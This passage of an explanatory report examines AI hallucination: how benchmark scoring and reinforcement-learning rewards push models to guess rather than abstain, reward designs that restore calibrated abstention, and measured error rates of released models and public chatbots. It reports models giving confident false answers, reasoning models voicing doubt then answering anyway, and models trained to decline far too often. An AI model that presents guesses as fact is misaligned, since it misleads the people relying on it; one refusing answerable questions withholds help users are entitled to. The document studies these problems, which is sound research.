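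This is positive when $q$ is greater than $t$ and negative when $q$ is smaller, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above $t$. The table shows the expected score for three levels of confidence:

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
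| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% confident should answer at the first three thresholds and abstain at the last. The same rule applies if wrong answers lose no points and an abstention earns $t$ points. For example, if abstaining earns 75% of the credit, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident.

Error penalties are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add the open rubric, which states the scoring rule in the question itself. This lets one model do well under any penalty, by guessing when errors are not penalized and abstaining when the penalty is high. When the rule is hidden, a model has no basis for deciding whether to guess, and a cautious model will beat less cautious ones under some penalties and lose to them under others.

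### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply that may contain hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

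Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards belongs to a much larger collection that includes some tests where "I don't know" is the right answer. The lack of credit for abstaining also matters less in some tests. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, so the model has little reason to abstain.

Two OpenAI models show how accuracy can hide a large difference in errors. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions without stating a scoring rule, then asked them again and told the models that only correct answers count, so they should make their best guess.

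| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without a rule, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini answered an additional 61.7% of the questions and moved slightly ahead. Only about one in eleven of these extra guesses was right (5.8% of all questions, against 55.9% answered wrongly), so GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it could not answer.

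### Testing open rubrics on four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would favour a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method had three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model receives both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
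3. If they are, the system returns the first answer. If not, it abstains.

They first used a closed rubric, with no scoring rule in the question. They reported accuracy and a second score that subtracts a point for each error. That second score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5 this is 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44 without the check and 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14 with it. The same calculation for all four models, accurate to about a percentage point, gives:

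| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowered GPT-5's rate of wrong answers by about 30 points and its rate of correct answers by 7 points. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave the check out.

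They then repeated the test with open rubrics. Each cell in the next table shows the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, closed | Accuracy, open | Penalty of 1, closed | Penalty of 1, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
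| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With an open rubric, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including penalties of 3 and 9. Accuracy rose because Kalai and colleagues changed the method for cases where errors carry no penalty. There is no reason to abstain in those cases, so the check picked the better of the two answers instead. It was therefore a different check from the one that lowered accuracy under the closed rubric.

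The third column of scores shows that a penalty makes the check worthwhile even if the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating the rule in the question also helps, because the models adjust to it. Without any check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score under a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18.

The models did not adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so always abstaining would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

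*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found prompts less effective at getting models to abstain. The researchers warned frontier models of severe penalties on standard benchmarks and told them that they could abstain. The models typically did so less than 1% of the time, while getting more than 10% of the questions wrong. The benchmarks included school mathematics problems, where a model may have less sign that it is wrong than it does with an obscure fact. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that models have learned to give any answer rather than none, and that developers should correct this in training.

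### How ordinary rewards weaken abstention

The standard correct-or-nothing reward in reinforcement learning creates the same incentive as accuracy scoring. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models this way on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on questions without an answer, such as word problems with a necessary number removed. Refusals fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards.

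*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain. One question gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they came from, and they were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so.

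Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question, but reinforcement learning with checkable rewards then reduced it, so not every stage of post-training encourages guessing. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and reasoning has had mixed effects on abstention in newer models, which suggests that the decline in abstention is not universal.

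Ordinary rewards can also leave a model's stated confidence useless. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about supplied passages, some of which lacked the necessary facts. They asked the model to state its confidence as a number and measured its calibration error:

| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
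|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary rewards | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewards for calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with ordinary rewards, the model was apparently almost always certain of its answers. If it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be 1 minus its accuracy, or 0.37 on the trained task and 0.46 on the others, which are exactly the errors in the second row. Calibration seems to have improved on the trained task and worsened on the others, but the error on the trained task apparently fell only because the model gave more correct answers.

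### Rewarding abstention

A simple way to get a model to abstain again is to train it on some questions whose correct answer is "I don't know." Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the models for declining them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable problems instead of 8%, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters barely changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

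Refusals on unanswerable factual questions rose too, from 9% to 99% in the same Qwen model. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned the limits of their knowledge. However, all their answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on the factual test, so the result could also mean that the models refuse too often.

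Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, changed the reward instead. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. For comparison, they trained other models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error or an abstention.

The difference matters because the training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the two-value reward gives all of them −1, and the model learns nothing from the group. The three-value reward puts the abstentions above average, so they become more likely. If the group also contains a correct answer, that answer gets the highest reward, so training does not favour abstaining on every question.

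The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions, without any lookup:

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-value reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-value reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two-value reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
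| Qwen2.5 7B, three-value reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two trained versions of each model differ only in their rewards, so their results are good evidence that the reward itself changes how often a model guesses. The three-value reward cut wrong answers by more than two thirds, but it also cut Qwen's correct answers by about a third compared with the two-value reward. About 40% of the answers the two models still gave were wrong.

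Wei and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning with "I don't know" as the target for questions a model got wrong in all 256 attempts. For Qwen, this produced about as few errors as the three-value reward (11.3%) but only 9.8% correct answers. The fixed examples seem to have taught the model to decline too often, while reinforcement learning could reward it for correct answers.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

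A developer can instead train a model to answer every question and state how likely the answer is to be right. Damani and colleagues used the reward

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for weather forecasts. If the answer's true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward works out to

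$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q^2 - (c-q)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence is accurate. The first term grows with $q$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, and 0.20 if it states 100%.

Some scoring rules for forecasts don't work here. If the penalty is logarithmic, like the cross-entropy used in pretraining, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose.

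Calibration error on the trained task fell to 0.03 (last row of the calibration table above), with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of this improvement came from the change in reward, since prompting the model trained with ordinary rewards to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On the other tests, the error was still 0.21, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

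The Brier reward is closely related to thresholds, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, show. Suppose a program gives the model's answer if the stated confidence is at least $t$ and abstains otherwise. Wu and colleagues rescale the rewards so that a correct answer earns 1, an error −1 and an abstention $2t-1$, which leaves the threshold at $t$. If every threshold is equally likely, a correct answer earns on average

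$$\int_0^c 1\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2c - c^2$$

and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. These are exactly the values that Damani and colleagues' formula gives. Training a model to state accurate confidence therefore prepares it for every threshold at once.

Wu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics. On SimpleQA, its calibration error was similar to those of the much larger Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. A model can therefore be good at judging whether its answers are correct without knowing many facts.

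### Following a threshold in the prompt

Neither method lets a user set the threshold and have the model itself decide whether to answer. Wu and colleagues tried to train a model to do this by putting a random threshold in each training prompt and applying the matching penalty, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. They attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds. Mohamadi and colleagues, who trained a separate model for each penalty, argued that one model lacks the capacity to handle all the penalties.

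*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a simpler cause. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has four wrong answers and four abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the rewards lie 0.5 above and below the average, and with a penalty of 9, they lie 4.5 above and below. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both into +1 and −1, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

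He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties could then dominate training, so they multiplied all rewards by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. This shrinks the rewards at high thresholds without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. They trained a four-billion-parameter model and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

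One model can therefore learn to adjust its caution to different thresholds, but a threshold does not guarantee the accuracy requested. A user who asked for 90% accuracy got 81%.

Training with penalties can also make a model abstain too often. If the model abstains in every response to a question, all the rewards are equal and GRPO provides no gradient toward answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse and proposes a fix. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly targets coverage, the share of questions the model answers. It finds the confidence threshold that lets the model answer the most questions within a chosen error rate, and updates that threshold as the model improves. It then rewards the model for assigning confidence above the threshold to correct answers and below it to wrong ones.

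### Objections

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state a confidence threshold, so a test with an open rubric measures how a model responds to an instruction it rarely gets in ordinary use. A model could learn to be careful only when the prompt mentions penalties. GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% when the prompt encouraged guessing, so a single instruction can have a large effect.

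A developer could set the threshold for the user, for instance in the hidden instructions of a medical application. *I-CALM* (2026) studies a version of this in which the prompt describes the payoffs and the model stays unchanged. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and no single value suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator.

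Abstention also makes a model less useful. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and many users would find that frustrating even if most of its guesses would have been wrong. In He and colleagues' tests, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 cut wrong answers from roughly 26% of questions to 10%, but also cut correct answers from roughly 55% to 41%. Scoring every response as correct, wrong or an abstention somewhat exaggerates this loss of usefulness, because a model can also give a vaguer answer or ask for more context.

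Thresholds are only as reliable as the model's confidence estimates. A model that is 95% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time will answer at a threshold of 0.9 and lose an average of 2 points per question. Consistency checks such as semantic entropy miss any misconception that the model repeats. Better incentives can teach a model to act on its uncertainty, but they don't help it catch an error when it has no sign that it is wrong.

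The role of leaderboards is the least tested part of the argument. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimize for accuracy scores and so preserve hallucination. Their experiment shows that open rubrics would give a better score to a model with the consistency check, but not that developers would respond by releasing models that hallucinate less. The reward experiments are stronger evidence about training, but a leaderboard affects a model only through its developer's decisions.

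Developers evidently care about more than benchmark accuracy, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its frequent abstentions made it less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. A direct test of the account would compare models released before and after a major leaderboard changed its scoring. The results would be hard to interpret, because newer models also differ in their training text, size and access to search.

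## Error rates of released models in tests and in use

Published hallucination rates for models released in the past year or so range from about 4% to 88%. Much of the difference comes from what testers count as an error and what they divide the errors by.

### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

One of the most widely quoted rates comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test of factual knowledge, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. In the current version, models answer without search or other tools, and a grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

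Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, gives this formula:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. It measures how often the model guesses when it should abstain, not how often a user gets a false answer.

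Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. *AA-Omniscience* reports that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 in the original test, so it answered 37% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was 86%, because those wrong answers are divided by the 43% of questions it didn't answer correctly. A reader who takes 86% to be the share of all questions answered wrongly overestimates GPT-5.5's errors by more than a factor of two.

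The table shows similar calculations for other models. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro comes from *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, the figures for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from an announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026), and the exact rate for Gemini 4 Carbon from *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026).

| Model (reasoning setting) | Test version | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
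|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 1 | 56% | 88% | about 39% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 1.1 | at least 45% | 4.2% | at most 2.3% |

Voss writes that Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time, but this misreads the formula, which gives the rate as a share of the answers that were not correct. The article also states that Carbon has the lowest rate among models with at least 45% of answers correct. At most 55% of Carbon's answers were therefore not correct, so it hallucinated in at most 2.3% of all its answers (4.2% of 55%).

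OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is not among the three leading entries that Artificial Analysis names for accuracy, net score or hallucination rate.

### A cautious model and a knowledgeable one

Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score in the current test, while Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate. The three highest net scores all belong to versions of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of the three is 64, so Carbon can't have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly. It must have declined or only partly answered between a third and just over half of them, compared with about 9% for Fable 5.2.

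When Carbon gave a full answer, it was right at least 95% of the time, compared with about 87% for Fable 5.2. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and Fable 5.2 scores higher. If it subtracted nine points instead, the same answers would give Fable 5.2 about −29 and Carbon at least 24.

Carbon's rate may also depend on how much it reasons. Artificial Analysis lists 4% for the medium setting. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports 11% for Carbon, up from 4% for Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon. The article appeared the day after Carbon's launch, when Artificial Analysis was reporting its main results for the high setting. If the 11% is for that setting, both Carbon figures can be right, and Carbon guessed more often when it reasoned more.

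The Fable scores reflect more than one model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's system could pass a question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, if it flagged the question for safety reasons. This happened in about 8% of tasks across all of Artificial Analysis's tests, mostly on scientific questions. The current page labels the Fable 5.2 results "Default Fallback", which suggests a similar arrangement.

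None of these results comes from a clean single pass, because the models could reason before answering.

### A rate that can rise as a model learns

Under this formula, a model's hallucination rate can rise when it answers more questions correctly, even if it gives no more false answers. Suppose a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong and abstains on the other 90, which is close to Fable 5.2's result. Its hallucination rate is 120/210, or 57%. If it then answers ten of those 90 correctly, the rate rises to 120/200, or 60%.

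This affects a leaderboard that developers watch. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. The model in the example would score 7.9 + 2.14 = 10.04 points before learning the ten facts and 8.0 + 2.0 = 10.00 afterwards. It would lose only 0.04 points, but a sensible score would have risen.

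At the other extreme, a model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0% and earns the full 5 points for it. A low rate therefore doesn't require much knowledge. The third-lowest rate in the current test, 8%, is LFM3-1.7B's, which by its name has only 1.7 billion parameters. The share of all questions answered wrongly avoids the first problem but is also 0% for a model that declines every question, so it has to appear next to accuracy.

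### Changes since late 2025

In the original test in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found only three models with a net score above zero, the highest being 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later raised the best score to 33, and Fable 5.1 scored about 43 in September 2026. These models took the same test, so the improvement is real. Much of the improvement came from answering more questions correctly. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis had measured up to then, but it gave false answers to almost a quarter of the questions.

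Scores on version 1.1, from October 2026, are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions, dropping those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower as a result.

Dropping easy questions changes some of the published measures but not others. If GPT-5.5 gets 57 of 100 questions right and 37 wrong, and 20 that it got right are then dropped, its accuracy falls from 57% to 46%, its share of wrong answers rises from 37% to 46%, and its net score falls from 20 to 0. Its hallucination rate stays at 86%, because the formula ignores correct answers. But the new and corrected questions can change that rate, so even the hallucination rates of the two versions aren't directly comparable.

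Fable 5.2's net score of 67 is still good evidence of progress, since changing the questions lowered most scores and Fable 5.1 scored only 43 on the easier set. The size of the gain is unclear.

Hallucination rates have not all moved in the same direction:

- **Google's fell sharply.** Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in the old version, and Argon and Carbon have about 4% in the new one. A change of questions is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's higher overall score partly to fewer hallucinations.
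- **Anthropic's rose at least twice.** The rate of Claude Opus 5 was 14 points above that of its predecessor, at 50%, because it answered more often when uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Its score on the test nevertheless improved by 7 points. Fable 5.1's rate was 9 points above Fable 5's, but its share of wrong answers among all questions was only about 2 points higher, and the two models' net scores were level.

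These results bear on the argument that hallucination persists because leaderboards reward guessing. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its overall ranking in version 4.0. With that change, a prominent leaderboard began to penalize wrong answers. Google's later models guess far less, which fits the argument, but some of Anthropic's later models guess more. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the ranking influenced either change.

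### Errors in longer work

A short factual question has one answer to check, but a report or legal memo contains many claims. HalluHard, the conversation test by Fan and colleagues, therefore gives most of its rates as a share of claims, not of questions or answers. Even with web search, about half of GPT-5.2's claims about research papers went beyond the cited source. HalluHard counts such claims as errors even when they are true, so it partly measures careless citation.

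Artificial Analysis uses another method in Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that it runs with Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. In each of 120 tasks, a model reads case documents and writes a document such as a memo or a deposition summary. To check the work, one model lists statements that may be false and quotes the evidence, and another re-examines each one and can dismiss it. A task scores zero if the work contains even one serious hallucination.

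The check covers statements that contradict the case documents, content that the documents do not contain, and claims about the matter that have no basis in the record. It tests faithfulness, whereas AA-Omniscience tests factuality. It does not check references to statutes or earlier court decisions, so a memo that relied on an invented court case could pass, even though lawyers have become notorious for this error.

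The number of hallucinations per task also leaves out tasks that a model did not finish. A model that gave up on the hardest tasks might look more reliable by this measure, although it would score zero on those tasks by the other measures.

### Why rates from different tests do not match

The same answers can produce very different rates. The table uses the results that Kalai and colleagues reported for SimpleQA when the prompt stated no scoring rule:

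| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 21% | 77% |
| Questions the model answered | 57% | 79% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 25% | 97% |

The first row shows how often a user would receive a false answer, and the second shows how far a user could trust an answer. The third uses the AA-Omniscience formula, though SimpleQA's results have no separate category for partial answers. GPT-5-mini looks almost four times as reliable as o4-mini in the first and third rows but only somewhat better in the second. All three measures are legitimate, and a news report could call any of them the hallucination rate.

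Even with a common denominator, error rates from different tests would not be comparable, because the questions differ too. Test builders remove easy questions, as Artificial Analysis did, because they want questions that separate good models from bad ones. A model that gets 12% of the remaining questions wrong may make far fewer errors on the questions people usually ask. It could also make more if users ask about their own towns or employers, which a test drawn from authoritative sources largely omits.

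Error rates also depend on whether a model can use tools such as search. AA-Omniscience is run without search, HalluHard is run both with and without it, and the chatbots that most people use can often search. Both tests rely on a grading model to identify errors, and that model makes mistakes. When a measured error rate is as low as Carbon's, a small share of grading mistakes could account for much of it.

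### Chatbots as the public uses them

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots by asking them the same questions every day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's staff questioned leading chatbots for ten weeks, then judged repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

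Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive subjects. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

Repeating a test daily can show that a chatbot answers the same question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, whereas a test on either day alone would be misleading. The cause of such a change is harder to identify, because the model may have confabulated, the search results may have changed overnight, or the company may have updated the chatbot. Asking each of the 22 questions daily for ten weeks yields 1,540 answers per chatbot, but those answers cover only 22 subjects.

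The Open Data Institute (ODI) also tested models on questions about British public services, such as "What is Capital Gains Tax". Every model's answers varied greatly in quality, with a long tail of poor ones. When the prompt included example answers, the models gave shorter, less accurate answers. The institute compared answers with information on gov.uk, the government's website, so a true statement that the site doesn't support could count against a model.

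In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a larger study from October 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of answers, according to Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025).

That percentage is a share of whole answers, and an answer could fail without containing a false statement, because the journalists also judged sourcing, context and whether it separated opinion from fact. The journalists worked for news organizations, which have their own interest in how assistants use their reporting. All the questions were about news.

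An earlier BBC study, in February 2025, found significant problems in more than half of answers, and factual errors in almost a fifth of those that cited BBC content, DW reports. The drop to 45% in the second study could be an improvement, or it could result from that study's much wider range of countries and languages. Both studies are now more than a year old and provide little evidence about current assistants.

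The fact-checking organisation Full Fact found that xAI's chatbot Grok had said a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. Grok had also wrongly said that police footage of a London rally came from a 2020 protest. These cases show that such errors reach the public, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because fact-checkers found them while examining material chosen for being disputed or popular.

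### Invented citations in court

Courts provide the clearest record of harm from invented references. According to Voss, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases and used eight invented quotations.

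The tracker counts court cases, not citations or answers, so a case with 15 invented decisions counts the same as a case with a single invented quotation. The total can't show how often a model invents a citation, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many citations they ask it for.

The eightfold rise in cases could have happened even if models were getting better. If ten times as many lawyers used AI and the models invented citations half as often, the number of cases would still rise fivefold. Judges and opposing lawyers also look for fabricated citations more carefully now that they know about them, which would raise the count even if nothing else changed.

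In each of these cases, a model invented a reference and the person who filed the document did not look it up. The tracker does not include inventions that a lawyer caught before filing or those that nobody has noticed since. A count of fabricated citations also leaves out cases where a chatbot cites a real case for something the court never decided, an error that a search for the case's name would not reveal.

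### Errors that readers miss

Records of errors in use are incomplete because people often don't notice the errors. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, on why users follow wrong advice from automated systems. Some "overlook cues signalling errors", and others trust the system's judgement more than their own. This finding covers automated systems in general. Chatbots may be harder to check than most because their false answers are as fluent as their true ones.

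Better models could make users less likely to catch the remaining errors. A user who finds a mistake in every third answer learns to check every answer, but checking seems like wasted effort if only one in fifty is wrong. The number of false statements people accept could therefore fall more slowly than error rates in tests, and counts of reported cases would not show the difference.
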